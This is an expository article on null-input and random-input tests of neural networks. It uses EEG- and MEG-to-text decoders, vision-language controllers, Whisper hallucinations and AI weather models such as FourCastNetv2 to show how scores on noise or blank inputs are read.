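# Null and random-input tests of trained neural networks

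## What a null-input test is and how its result is read

A null-input test measures how much a trained neural network's score depends on one of its inputs. The tester replaces that input with something that carries no information about the right answer, such as random noise or a blank image, and scores the outputs against the same answers as before. If the score barely changes, the network can reach it without that input. Researchers have run such tests on systems that turn brain signals into text, on driving planners and robot controllers, and on vision-language models, which take a picture together with a written question. They disagree over what it means when a network produces orderly output from a meaningless input. Some take it as a sign that the network never learned to use the input, some as a sign of a stable model, and some as a by-product of how networks extrapolate beyond their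 training data.

### A network as a fitted function

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training uses a collection of examples, each an input paired with its correct output, and adjusts the weights in small steps until the function's outputs on those examples are close to the correct ones. The goal is to capture the input-output mapping, or how the correct output depends on the input, such as which patterns in a chest X-ray go with pneumonia or which sounds go with which words. But training only reduces the error, and there are often ways to get a low error without using the input. If seven X-rays in ten are healthy, a function that always outputs "healthy" is right 70% of the time.

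An ordinary test score cannot show whether a model uses its input. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control* (de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem for vision-language models that steer simulated vehicles. If the simulator penalises collisions heavily, a controller that always slows down scores well without using the camera.

The test can be written down in two lines. Let f be the network, xᵢ the input under test for item i, zᵢ whatever else goes into the network, yᵢ the correct output, and s a rule that scores one output (for accuracy, 1 if right and 0 if wrong). Let nᵢ be a null input, which the tester generates without regard to yᵢ. Then:

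real score = average over all items of s( f(xᵢ, zᵢ), yᵢ )

null score = average over all items of s( f(nᵢ, zᵢ), yᵢ )

The answers yᵢ and the side input zᵢ are the same in both lines. The tester leaves zᵢ intact, and it may be enough to determine the answer by itself. One example of a side input is the written question that accompanies a picture. A less obvious example is the preceding words in a text generator, which predicts each word from the ones before it. Under teacher forcing, the evaluator supplies the correct preceding words instead of the network's own, and these reveal much of the sentence regardless of what happens to the signal the network is supposed to decode.

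In 2001 Leo Breiman proposed an early version of this idea for random forests, which are predictors built from many decision trees. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) describes the method as shuffling one column of a data table and taking the resulting rise in error as that column's importance. Each row gets some other row's value in the shuffled column and keeps its own values in the rest.

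### Kinds of null input

The simplest null input is no input at all. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026), three models still answered between 34% and 38% of questions correctly, over twelve benchmarks, after the experimenters had taken the picture out of the prompt. (How impressive that is depends on what guessing would earn on the same questions.)

Many networks will not run with an input missing, so testers supply a blank (a uniform grey, white or black image, or digital silence). *Seeing without Looking* (2026) uses a black picture of fixed size for its "no-image" condition, because some of the models do not accept a prompt without a picture. The condition's name can mislead, since a model may respond to the black picture as an image.

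White noise consists of random values drawn independently at every position, like the static on an old television. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) included white noise in a large test of the speech recogniser Whisper. The generated clips lasted from a tenth of a second to thirty seconds and covered a range of volumes.

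Matched noise is random too, but shares chosen statistics with real data. The simplest version copies only the average and the spread. *Unlocking Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2025) trained a decoder on magnetic recordings of brain activity, then tested it on noise with the same scale and variance as the recordings. Such noise can still be white, meaning that each value is independent of its neighbours, whereas neighbouring values in a photograph or a brain recording tend to be similar. Phase scrambling also preserves a signal's balance of slow and fast fluctuations. As Geirnaert, Bertrand and colleagues explain in *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026), it splits the signal into sine waves, shifts each by a random amount without changing its strength, and adds them up again. This removes sharp events in the signal, such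 as the onsets of syllables.

A mismatched input is a real input from the wrong item. *RAG-based EEG-to-Text Translation Using Deep Learning and LLMs* (2026), which decodes sentences from EEG (electrical activity measured at the scalp), got a baseline by shuffling the recordings across sentences and running them through the same pipeline. A tester can also mismatch the speech that the output is compared with, instead of the input. Geirnaert and colleagues compare the decoder's unchanged output with speech from another part of the recording.

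Noise and blanks are usually out-of-distribution inputs, meaning they are unlike anything in the training data. A mismatched input resembles the training data when taken alone, though its combination with the side input may be unusual. The choice of null input can change the conclusion of the test. In *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models to rate how concrete a word is on a five-point scale, which can be done without a picture. One model, InternVL3, had a typical error of 0.88 with no picture, 1.00 with a white one, 1.50 with a mismatched one and 1.70 with noise.

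A null input contains none of the original information, so a partly degraded input does not count as one. *Seeing without Looking* also mixes each picture with noise using the formula (1 − p) × picture + p × noise, with p set to 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Only the inputs at p = 1 are null. At the lower settings some of the picture remains, so the experiment measures how well the network tolerates noise.

The driving study by de Curtò and colleagues puts several kinds side by side. For each frame from the simulator the prompt stays fixed and only the image changes:

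| Image supplied | Kind of input | Question |
|---|---|---|
| The true frame | Real | Reference |
| The true frame, second call | Real | How often does the model disagree with itself? |
| None | Absent | Is the prompt enough? |
| Uniform grey | Blank | Does the image matter at all? |
| Random colours | White noise | Does any content matter? |
| Another frame, same scenario | Mismatched | Does this particular frame matter? |
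| A frame from another scenario | Mismatched | Does the general scene matter? |
| The true frame, flipped across the lanes | Counterfactual | Do left and right change places? |

The flipped frame is a counterfactual input, not a null input. It is a realistic input altered so that the correct output changes in a known way. A model that steers by the picture should now go right where it went left.

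The second call measures the noise floor, the rate at which a model gives different answers when it gets the identical input twice. Models served over a network can do this even with their randomness setting at zero. One model in the study gave the same answer to the same image only 21% of the time, so its noise floor was 79%. Replacing the image with a grey one changed 77% of its answers, which is no more than the noise floor, so the test gives no evidence that the model's answers depended on the image.

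### How the output looks and how it scores

A network's output on noise has two properties that are easy to confuse. The first is its appearance, such as whether text is fluent or a weather map is plausible. The second is the null score, which measures how well the output agrees with the correct answers for the real items.

Whisper shows that a model can write fluent English on null inputs even when its null score would be poor. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) played the large-v3 version 42 clips of room tone, the faint background sound of a quiet room. It wrote words for 61.9% of them and at least a punctuation mark for every one. Barański and colleagues used 301,317 sound files that contained no speech and got text for 40.3%. About a quarter of those outputs were "thank you" and a tenth were "thanks for watching", presumably because the training data included video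 subtitles. Yet large-v3 has a word error rate of 3.5% on clean recordings of read English, which it could not reach without using the sound. Its null score would be poor because phrases like "thanks for watching" match the transcripts of almost no real recordings.

Most null inputs have no correct output. Silence is an exception for Whisper, because the correct transcript is empty and any words are an error. In *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2*, Lizerbram, Stevenson and colleagues (2025) started a weather-forecasting network from random global states, scaled to resemble the distributions of real weather data, and got smooth, coherent fields after a few six-hour steps. No real weather followed from those states, so there was no correct forecast to compare these fields with. Their smoothness describes only how they look and doesn't show how much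 the network's forecasts depend on the starting state when that state is real.

Equal scores are weaker evidence than equal outputs that a network ignores xᵢ. A network that ignores xᵢ gives the same output for the real and null versions of every item, so its two scores are identical. But a network that uses xᵢ can also get the same score in both runs, by being right on different items in each. It therefore helps to count how many individual outputs change as well.

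### Training on noise as well as testing on it

The tests described so far train the network on real inputs and use noise only at test time. A tester can also replace the inputs with noise during training, which gives four training/test combinations: real/real, real/noise, noise/noise and noise/real. *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (Jo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that EEG decoders scored much the same in all four.

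Real/real is the ordinary score, and it lumps together everything the network has to go on.

The real/noise test, the basic null-input test, measures what a network trained on real data can still do when its input is noise that carries no information. It requires no retraining, so it takes little compute and tests the same network that somebody may want to use. Its weakness is that the noise is usually out-of-distribution. A low score may reflect the missing information, a bad reaction to unfamiliar input, or both, and we can't tell from the score alone how much each contributes.

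Noise/noise removes that ambiguity but requires a second training run. The new network learns from the start that the input is useless, and the noise at the test resembles the noise it trained on. Hooker and Mentch make the same point about shuffled columns, noting that a model retrained on the shuffled column does not have to extrapolate at the test. Noise/noise isolates how much of the score can come from regularities in the answers, the side inputs, and the knowledge already in a pretrained component. Random noise added during training can also improve a network's performance on new data, so a gain from adding a brain signal to text might come from the signal's randomness. Noise/noise controls for this effect too, which is why *Decoding EEG Brain Activity for Multi-Modal Natural Language Processing* (2021) includes a comparison network that received the intact text plus random vectors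 instead of EEG.

The test has to be scored on new examples, because a large network can memorise which noise pattern went with which answer and so score very well on its training set. Chaibub Neto (2018), in *Detecting Learning vs Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks to sort pullovers from coats after replacing every pixel with Gaussian noise. The networks fitted the training examples, but their accuracy on new noise stayed around 50%, the level expected from guessing.

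Noise/real is a control. The network was trained on noise, so it could not learn the mapping from the input, and real data at test should not help it. If it still scores higher than in noise/noise, something other than that training, perhaps a pretrained component, is extracting information from the data. Geirnaert and colleagues discuss a similar test, in which researchers train decoders on misaligned brain and speech recordings and test them on aligned ones. They object that this tests whether the model learned anything from training, not whether the brain signal follows the speech.

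For a network that has learned to use its input, real/real should stand clearly above the other three.

### A worked example

Suppose a network sorts X-rays into "healthy" and "ill", and 70% of the test items are healthy. The chance level, the score of the best guess made without any input, is 70%: say "healthy" every time. Now let the network output "healthy" for a share q of the null inputs. The null inputs have nothing to do with the answers, so, if there is no side input, its expected accuracy is

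0.7 × q + 0.3 × (1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4 × q

which lies between 30% and 70%. Apart from luck in a small sample, a null score cannot exceed the chance level unless information is getting in by another route.

A network that scores 90% on real X-rays and 70% on null inputs is using the X-rays. Without them, it predicts the more common class and scores 70%, which is that class's share of the cases. The other 20 points depend on the image, but not necessarily on the lungs. If one hospital prints a label in the corner of its X-rays and has more ill patients, the label is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in this dataset but is not what the task is about. Replacing the X-ray with noise removes both the label and the lungs, so the null score is the same whichever one the network uses.

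A larger fall, from 90% to 30%, would mean no more, because it would only show that the network happens to output "ill" for noise. The sensible baseline is the chance level or the null score, whichever is higher.

With 71% accuracy on real inputs and 70% on null inputs, the network has most likely learned nothing beyond the class frequencies. On 1,000 test items the standard error of a 70% accuracy is about 1.4 points, so a one-point difference could easily be due to chance. However, a network that recognises 80% of the healthy cases and 50% of the ill ones also scores 71% (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5), and it does use the X-ray, since it outputs "ill" for half of the ill patients and only a fifth of the healthy ones. If nearly all the outputs on the real X-rays are "healthy", the first explanation is the right one.

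In the last case, the network scores 90% on real inputs and 88% on null inputs. By the formula above, a network with no other source of information could not be expected to exceed 70% on null inputs, so about 18 points come from somewhere else. The first possibility to check is a side input, such as a doctor's note that mentions a cough and fever. Another is a careless null input. If the tester replaces the pixels but keeps each image's original size, and ill patients come from a ward with a different scanner, the network can infer the answer from the size. The X-ray adds only two points to what the network can do without it. It is harder to tell whether the network uses the X-ray when both sources are present, because two inputs that carry the same information can substitute for each other.

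### Random labels and random weights

People sometimes cite two other well-known checks that use randomness as if they were null-input tests. The first leaves the inputs unchanged and randomises the training labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, did this with CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. An Inception network reached 100% accuracy on the randomly labelled training pictures and 9.78% on the test pictures, where guessing would give 10%. The check measures whether a type of network, with its training procedure, can memorise arbitrary labels, not whether a particular network uses its input. A network that has memorised random labels depends closely on its input, since only the details of each picture distinguish one label from another. The ability to memorise random labels also doesn't show that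 networks memorise ordinary data. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, found that some real examples are consistently easy after a single pass through the training set, as one would expect if the network picks up shared patterns, while random inputs are all about equally hard.

The second check randomises the network's weights to test methods for explaining a model's output. Saliency methods, for example, produce a map of the pixels that supposedly mattered for an output. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that such a map ought to change when the learned weights are destroyed, and also when the network has been trained on shuffled labels. Maps from the plain gradient method did change. Those from a popular method called Guided Backpropagation stayed almost the same as successive layers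 were randomised, and they resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which involves no training. A failure discredits the explanation method but has no bearing on the model's accuracy. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the two checks necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be of no practical use. Newer tools have since failed the weight check too. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into supposedly meaningful features, can get surprisingly similar interpretability scores on a language model with random weights and on a fully trained one.

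## The view that a score which survives noise shows the input was never learned

If a network scores as well on noise as on real data, one explanation is that it never learned the input-output mapping. The argument for this starts from statistical independence. The tester draws the noise without regard to the answers, so the noise carries no information about them, and no amount of computation can add any. No network, whatever its size, can therefore beat the best blind guess from noise alone, except by luck.

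Most networks also receive a side input, which raises the ceiling. With s for the scoring rule, y for the correct answer and z for the side input, as before,

expected null score ≤ the highest expected value of s( g(z), y ) over all functions g

A high null score must therefore come from z or from regularities in the answers. The network also had both in the real run, along with the real input, so if the two scores are equal, the real input added nothing that the score can measure. Training strengthens this inference because it adjusts the weights to lower the error. If training had found a useful pattern in the input, the real score should have risen above what the network can achieve without one.

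A network may have learned to use an input that adds nothing to its score. If z is enough to determine the answer, as when a vision-language model can answer from the question alone, using the input might not raise the score. The tester can check this by removing z and repeating the comparison. If a noise/noise run scores equally well, having real inputs during training was no advantage either.

### Usable information

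Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this comparison into a quantity measured in bits. They wanted to measure how much a limited predictor can get out of an input. In classical information theory, an encrypted message carries as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text, because somebody with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. But the encrypted version is close to useless to any real reader.

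They fix a family V of functions, such as every possible setting of the weights in one type of network. Each function f in V takes either a real input x or a null input ∅ and assigns a probability to every possible answer. Then:

H(Y | ∅) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[∅](y) that any f in V achieves

H(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) that any f in V achieves

usable information = H(Y | ∅) − H(Y | X)

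The logarithmic penalty is 0 bits if the function gave the correct answer a probability of 1, is 1 bit if it gave a probability of one half, and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. H(Y | ∅) is the uncertainty that remains when the predictor has only the frequencies of the answers, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once it has the input.

The family V must meet a condition that Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance. For any prediction that a function in V makes, V must also contain a function that makes the same prediction whatever the input. This ensures that an extra input can never make predictions worse, so usable information is never negative. They also prove that usable information is zero when the input is independent of the answer, which is the independence argument again. If V contains all functions, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information.

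For a small case, take the X-ray network from the worked example that scored 71% when 70% of the patients were healthy. It outputs "healthy" for 80% of the healthy patients and 50% of the ill ones. Without the X-ray, the best prediction is a 70% chance of "healthy" for everybody, so

H(Y | ∅) = −0.7 × log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 × log₂ 0.3 = 0.881 bits

The network is right for 0.56 / 0.71 = 79% of the patients it labels "healthy" and 0.15 / 0.29 = 52% of those it labels "ill". Suppose that it assigns exactly these probabilities and that no other function in V does better. The average penalty is then 0.818 bits. The usable information is 0.881 − 0.818 = 0.063 bits, about 7% of the original uncertainty, while accuracy rose by only one percentage point.

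Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, apply the same subtraction to single items. For the X-rays it gives:

| Patient | Output | Share of patients | Probability of the correct answer without the X-ray | With the X-ray | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | "healthy" | 56% | 0.70 | 0.79 | +0.17 |
| Healthy | "ill" | 14% | 0.70 | 0.48 | −0.54 |
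| Ill | "ill" | 15% | 0.30 | 0.52 | +0.79 |
| Ill | "healthy" | 15% | 0.30 | 0.21 | −0.51 |

The weighted average of the last column is 0.063 bits. A negative entry means the prediction would have been better without the input. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that some of the items with the lowest values in two language datasets were mislabeled.

To estimate the quantity, they train two copies of the same model, one on the real inputs and the other on the same answers with every input replaced by an empty string. They then test both on new examples. A test-time swap instead keeps one trained network and changes its inputs. In a swap, a network that gets nothing from the X-rays can still score lower because it reacts badly to noise, but a separately trained null model, like the noise/noise network, would not show this drop.

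The two methods can also disagree in the other direction. A badly trained network may score the same on real and null inputs even though a better-trained network of the same type would find usable information in the real ones. Usable information depends on the best function in V, so it describes the data together with a type of network, not the particular network being tested. In practice, the estimate depends on how well the network is trained. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that their estimates had fallen to their lowest by the tenth pass through the training data because the models had become less certain of correct answers that they still gave, and test accuracy had barely declined. A low estimate can therefore be a sign of overfitting.

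For a side input, the measure must also discount what another attribute already reveals. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses these measures to test datasets, includes a conditional version that does this. For a text decoder, that attribute, Z, would be the preceding words, and the quantity of interest is H(Y | Z) − H(Y | X, Z).

### The EEG-to-text decoders

The best-known application of the argument is an experiment by Jo and colleagues. They examined a 2022 decoder design with impressive reported scores on ZuCo, a public collection of EEG recordings made while people read film reviews and Wikipedia sentences. An eye tracker registered when the reader looked at each word, so the signal could be cut into one piece per word. Each piece became 840 numbers for the signal's strength in eight frequency bands. A small network converts these numbers into input for a pretrained language model, which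 writes the sentence. Jo and colleagues used three language models, BART, Pegasus and T5. They divided the data by sentence, so that no test sentence appeared in training.

For the noise conditions they replaced the EEG features with random numbers from a normal distribution. The main score was BLEU-1, which is roughly the percentage of words in the output that also occur in the correct sentence, with a penalty for outputs that are too short. Here are the results for all four training/test combinations, with and without teacher forcing (TF):

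| Trained on / tested on | BART | BART, TF | Pegasus | Pegasus, TF | T5 | T5, TF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG / EEG | 13.69 | 39.31 | 8.47 | 38.18 | 16.64 | 43.50 |
| EEG / noise | 13.87 | 39.34 | 8.58 | 38.30 | 15.42 | 43.53 |
| Noise / EEG | 14.05 | 39.67 | 9.12 | 39.10 | 15.95 | 43.47 |
| Noise / noise | 14.22 | 39.69 | 9.06 | 39.17 | 15.54 | 43.63 |

BART did worst in the usual arrangement, where it was trained and tested on EEG. It did best, with a score of 14.22, when it never received any EEG. The differences are tiny and the order probably means nothing, but there is no sign that the brain signal helped.

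Teacher forcing nearly triples BART's scores in all four rows. After the correct words "the United States House of", a language model can produce "Representatives" with little help from a brain recording. If it gets a word wrong, the evaluator replaces it with the right one before the next prediction, so errors don't build up. Nobody could do this for a paralysed patient, because the correct words are what the system is supposed to find out.

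One of the test sentences is a lukewarm film review. With teacher forcing, the BART decoder trained and tested on EEG and the one trained and tested on noise gave identical output, which included the words "bad good movie, but it is it bad bad". The output is ungrammatical because the decoder predicted each word from the true review up to that point, rather than from its own previous words. Several of the words match the review, which raises the BLEU score.

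Without teacher forcing, the outputs are fluent but wrong. For the same review, the EEG version produced "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946," and the noise version produced a sentence about a man who had studied at the University of Virginia. Many outputs began with "He was", whatever the person had been reading, probably because ZuCo contains many biographical sentences from Wikipedia. If the input doesn't help distinguish sentences, a network minimises its error by predicting each word according to how common it is at that point, and the search for the most likely sentence then tends to start with the most likely opening. Networks often revert to a constant output when the input is unfamiliar, but here the repeated opening appeared with ordinary EEG. The roughly 14 BLEU points come from words that appear in almost any English sentence.

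The EEG version's output varied between reviews. For another review, it mentioned a member of the Democratic National Committee. The recording therefore had some effect on the text but did not bring it any closer to the right answer. Length is one possible cause of the variation, because the number of word-sized pieces in the input indicates how many words the sentence has. The noise had the same length as the EEG, so it contained this clue too.

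Jo and colleagues conclude that the models may be memorising patterns in the training text instead of learning from EEG. For BART and Pegasus, the evidence is about as good as a null-input test can provide, because the null score matches the real score with or without the side input, and training on noise doesn't lower the score. This doesn't show that EEG contains no information about what a person is reading, since the result, as with the encrypted message, applies to these networks and this amount of data.

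### T5's one-point gap

T5 fits the pattern less well. Without teacher forcing, the decoder trained on EEG scored 16.64 on EEG and 15.42 on noise. When Jo and colleagues repeated the experiments on a different mix of ZuCo recordings, the scores were 16.76 and 15.70. The study's other measures, such as word error rate, are also better on EEG than on noise. Jo and colleagues attribute T5's generally high scores to its pretraining, but they do not discuss this gap.

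In *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with eight models on the two editions of ZuCo. For the null condition, they used noise in both training and testing. T5 scored 16.59 with EEG and 15.50 with noise, again a gap of about a point.

All three gaps are in the same direction, so T5 may pick up a little from the EEG. However, the three measurements share many recordings, so they are not independent. When Jo and colleagues trained and tested T5 on noise with the second mix, it scored 16.26, only half a point below the EEG result. Across Zhang and colleagues' eight models, EEG scored higher in four and noise in four, with differences from +1.24 to −0.75.

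The Pegasus results suggest how much scores can vary for other reasons. On the second mix, the version trained on EEG scored 10.57 on EEG and 11.14 on noise, while the version trained on noise scored about 9.1 on both. Information in the test recordings can't explain the EEG-trained version's lead of 1.5 to 2 points, since it scored even higher on noise. The most likely explanation is ordinary variation between training runs, which start from different random weights or take the examples in a different order. Jo and colleagues report one score per combination, without error bars, so readers can't tell how large this variation is for T5.

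Settling the matter would require training several networks with different random seeds, averaging each network's noise score over many draws, and counting how many test items are independent. The mix that produced the 1.2-point gap has 1,407 test recordings. Suppose the difference between the EEG score and the noise score has a standard deviation of 10 points across items. If all 1,407 recordings were independent, the standard error of the average difference would be 0.27 points and the gap would be convincing. But several people read each sentence. If there are only 120 different sentences, and different readers' results for the same sentence rise and fall together, the standard error is 0.9 points and the gap could be due to chance.

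*RAG-based EEG-to-Text Translation Using Deep Learning and LLMs* makes a more careful comparison. Its baseline is an average over several random shuffles of the EEG. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test checks whether participants' mean scores on real EEG are higher than their mean baseline scores. The test ranks the differences by size and compares the total rank of the positive ones with that of the negative ones. The study also compares real and baseline scores sentence by sentence within each participant, over 50 sentences. Shuffled EEG would also help interpret the gap for T5. If the gap disappeared when the null input was somebody's real EEG for a different sentence, T5 was probably just reacting badly to noise.

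### Brain decoders that beat noise

Null baselines predate this dispute. *Brain-to-text*, a 2015 study using electrodes on the surface of the brain, trained comparison models on neural data shifted by half its length, with the labels left in place. The shifted data kept the normal properties of brain activity but no longer matched the words, so the comparison showed how well a dictionary and a language model performed by themselves. *Decoding EEG Brain Activity for Multi-Modal Natural Language Processing* found that adding random vectors to text reduced performance in every case but one. EEG features often helped classify sentence sentiment. When the task was to identify relations between people and things, the full EEG signal usually reduced performance more than noise did, though some individual frequency bands did better than noise.

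Since 2024 the noise comparison has become a standard recommendation. *A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* (2025) advises researchers to report it and to evaluate without teacher forcing, and *Evaluating EEG-to-text models through noise-based performance analysis* (2025) is based on it. At least one non-invasive decoder now clearly beats its noise baseline on text absent from its training data. It uses MEG, which measures the brain's magnetic field with sensors around the head.

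An earlier MEG decoder had a much larger gap between its scores on recordings and on noise, but the gap meant less. *NeuSpeech* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2024) adapted the speech recogniser Whisper to take MEG instead of sound. Without teacher forcing, it scored a BLEU-1 of 57.68 on recordings of people listening to stories and 0.0 on noise. The zero exaggerates the contrast because BLEU heavily penalises short outputs, and on noise the decoder wrote so little that it recovered only 1.5% of the correct words. An older decoder that kept producing generic sentences about "a long time" scored 9.21 on the same data, which is a fairer estimate of the score possible without much decoding.

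Even so, 57.68 is far above 9.21, so the network did use the MEG. But the dataset had only 661 different sentences in more than 29,000 recordings, and Yang and colleagues split it by recording, so nearly every test sentence must also have been in the training data, read to other listeners or in another session. The decoder could succeed by recognising which of 661 familiar sentences a person was hearing. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that results on held-out material were "relatively low". *Unlocking Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* quotes a BLEU-1 of 5 for NeuSpeech on stories it had not trained on, where picking words at random scores 6.

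The decoder in *Unlocking Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* trained on some 50 hours of MEG from one person listening to Sherlock Holmes audiobooks. The test passages came from separate sessions and were new to the network. It works in stages. A network first chooses a word for each piece of signal from a list of the 250 commonest words, which cover 68% of the text. A language model then favours word sequences that are plausible English, and finally fills in the words that are not on the list. The matched noise goes through the same stages. On a scale of 0 to 100, the BLEU-1 scores are:

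| Stage | MEG | Noise | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word choice alone | 19 | 7 | 12 |
| With plausible sequences favoured | 22 | 10 | 12 |
| With missing words filled in as well | 25 | 15 | 10 |

The scores are averages over five random seeds, with standard errors below one point, so the gap is much larger than run-to-run variation. The table also shows that the language model raises the score on MEG from 19 to 25 and the score on noise from 7 to 15. The study's headline comparison is between the 25 and a score of 7 for random words, an advantage of 18 points. The advantage falls to 10 points against the stricter baseline, which is noise sent through the same language model.

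The study also checks for a problem that a noise test cannot detect. Sensors drift slowly, and neighbouring sentences in a story tend to be about similar things, so a decoder might guess the topic from the state of the sensors. Noise input removes both the drift and the brain activity, so the score would fall whichever one the decoder used. The experimenters therefore compared a split in which training and test data came from the same sessions with one in which they came from different sessions. If drift had helped, test results should have been better with shared sessions, but word accuracy was 28.2% in both splits.

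The system is a modest success in absolute terms. Its word error rate is about 90%, and it needs the start time of each word. Without these times, BLEU-1 fell to 7 or 8, the same as for random words, although the letters in the output still matched better than chance. The study also lists a 2023 decoder based on fMRI, which measures blood flow in the brain. That decoder scored 24, five points above its own baseline, but it produces paraphrases because fMRI is too slow to separate words.

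The evidence is weaker for EEG. *Escaping the BLEU Trap* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SemKey, a decoder that is meant to break down when the signal is missing. SemKey first predicts four properties of the sentence from the EEG and puts them into a written prompt for a language model: topic, sentiment, length and how surprising the words are. The model's attention mechanism, which controls what it draws on when it writes each word, has to take its content from the EEG. The prompt and the words written so far only steer the selection. Given noise, SemKey writes gibberish such as a long row of the letter W, whereas GLIM, an earlier decoder, still produced fluent sentences that began with "He was".

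Wang and colleagues mainly use a retrieval test. They compare the decoder's text with the correct sentence and several random ones, and count how often the correct one is closest in meaning. With four candidates, SemKey got 50.5% on EEG and 25.0% on noise, which is chance. With 24 candidates, it got 16.2% on EEG and 4.2% on noise. The test sentences were new, and the EEG results varied little across seven random seeds.

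Much of this could come from coarse information. The sentences fall into two topics, film reviews and factual text, and SemKey identifies the topic correctly 83.5% of the time. If the topics were equally common and the decoder's text fitted every sentence on its chosen topic equally well, topic alone would give about 40% with four candidates and 7% with 24. SemKey does better, so it also picks up other information, perhaps sentiment and length. The network also receives the reader's identity and the name of the dataset, which may give clues to the topic without the EEG.

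SemKey's output contains 2.7% of the meaningful words in the correct sentence. On noise it produces gibberish and scores 0.04%, which is easy to beat. A collapsed decoder that writes one fixed sentence for every recording gets 2.0%. That decoder also beats SemKey on ordinary BLEU-1, by 11.9 to 9.0, which is why Wang and colleagues distrust that measure.

Zhang and colleagues blame the data. They report that none of their eight models was distinguishable from noise on ZuCo, and they argue that EEG changes too much between sessions for a network to learn from single readings. They recorded a new dataset, COFETT, in which two participants silently recalled the same sentences up to 16 times over several days. They had the network convert EEG into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents meaning, and correlated it with the embedding of the correct sentence instead of comparing words. The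 best model reached a correlation of 0.17 on EEG and 0.07 on noise. Its BLEU-1 scores, which measure word overlap, barely differed, at 16.23 on EEG and 16.04 on noise.

The BLEU scores on noise for COFETT match those for ZuCo to the second decimal for all eight models, although the recordings and sentences are different. Separate runs would be very unlikely to produce identical scores, so the noise condition was probably not rerun on the new data. As with NeuSpeech, the COFETT test consists of further repetitions of sentences from training. When Zhang and colleagues added recordings of sentences that were not in the test set, the correlation did not improve.

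## The view that orderly output from noise shows stability

Researchers in two studies found that AI weather models produced plausible weather maps from meaningless starting data. They argue that a model that can recover from noise is stable, and should also cope with the imperfect measurements that real forecasts start from. Jo and colleagues interpreted a similar result less favourably. When EEG decoders wrote fluent sentences from noise, they suspected that the decoders had never learned to use the brain signal.

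### Forecasts that become inputs

FourCastNetv2, from the chip company NVIDIA, takes in the state of the atmosphere at one moment. The input consists of 73 quantities, such as wind, temperature and humidity at different heights, at about a million points around the globe. The output is the same 73 quantities six hours later. The training examples come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. To forecast further ahead, the network takes its own output as the next input. With x₀ for the starting state and f for the network:

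state after 6 hours = f(x₀)

state after 12 hours = f( f(x₀) )

and so on. Such a run is called a rollout. An error in one step goes into the next. If f enlarged errors by 10% each time, they would be 200 times larger after two weeks, or 56 steps. If it shrank them by 10% each time, almost nothing would be left of them. But a network that shrank every difference between states would end up with the same forecast whatever the weather had been at the start.

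Long rollouts often fail. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine models for two simulated years each. In the original FourCastNet, temperatures and winds began to grow without limit after eight days. Microsoft's Aurora and SFNO, the design behind FourCastNetv2, ran for both years and kept their seasonal cycles. Huawei's Pangu-Weather also stayed bounded, but after about six months its temperatures stopped following the seasons and it settled into a nearly constant state.

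### Noise added to a hurricane

Lizerbram and colleagues started from the real state of the atmosphere on 13 September 2018, when Hurricane Florence was approaching the United States. They added independent Gaussian noise to every quantity at every grid point, with a spread of 2% to 50% of that quantity's standard deviation. They ran 30 84-hour forecasts at each noise level and took the point of lowest sea-level pressure as the storm's location. The track error stayed low and steady up to 10% noise and grew from 20% upwards, though even at 50% the storm moved in roughly the right direction.

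Much of the real state survives in these inputs, so this is not a null-input test. It is also an easier test of noise tolerance than the percentages make it seem. If the noise at each point is independent, averaging over a square of ten by ten points makes it ten times smaller, so 50% noise becomes 5%. At this resolution the square is about 250 kilometres wide, and a large low-pressure system is still visible after the averaging. A network that blends neighbouring points can reduce independent noise in much the same way, but it could not remove an error that all the neighbours shared.

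Lizerbram and colleagues also tried noise with a shifted mean, and the forecasts became nonsensical within a few steps. They suspect the cause is how the model rescales its inputs. It subtracts a fixed average from each quantity, so a shifted input is no longer centred on zero, and the offset may grow as it passes through the network. Even the smallest shift, 2% of each quantity's average, was large. For sea-level pressure, it means about 20 hectopascals everywhere on Earth, more than the usual difference between an ordinary day and a stormy one.

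Random errors are also milder than deliberately chosen ones. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) reports input changes that look like natural noise but make GenCast, another AI model, predict extreme events that do not exist.

### Starting from nothing but noise

In their second experiment, Lizerbram and colleagues drew the whole starting state at random from one of four distributions (normal, lognormal, uniform and chi-squared), scaled to match the real data. In all four cases, sea-level pressure became a smooth, coherent field within 84 hours, but surface pressure stayed noisy. Relative humidity high in the atmosphere formed smooth patterns but kept some of the physically impossible negative values from the random start.

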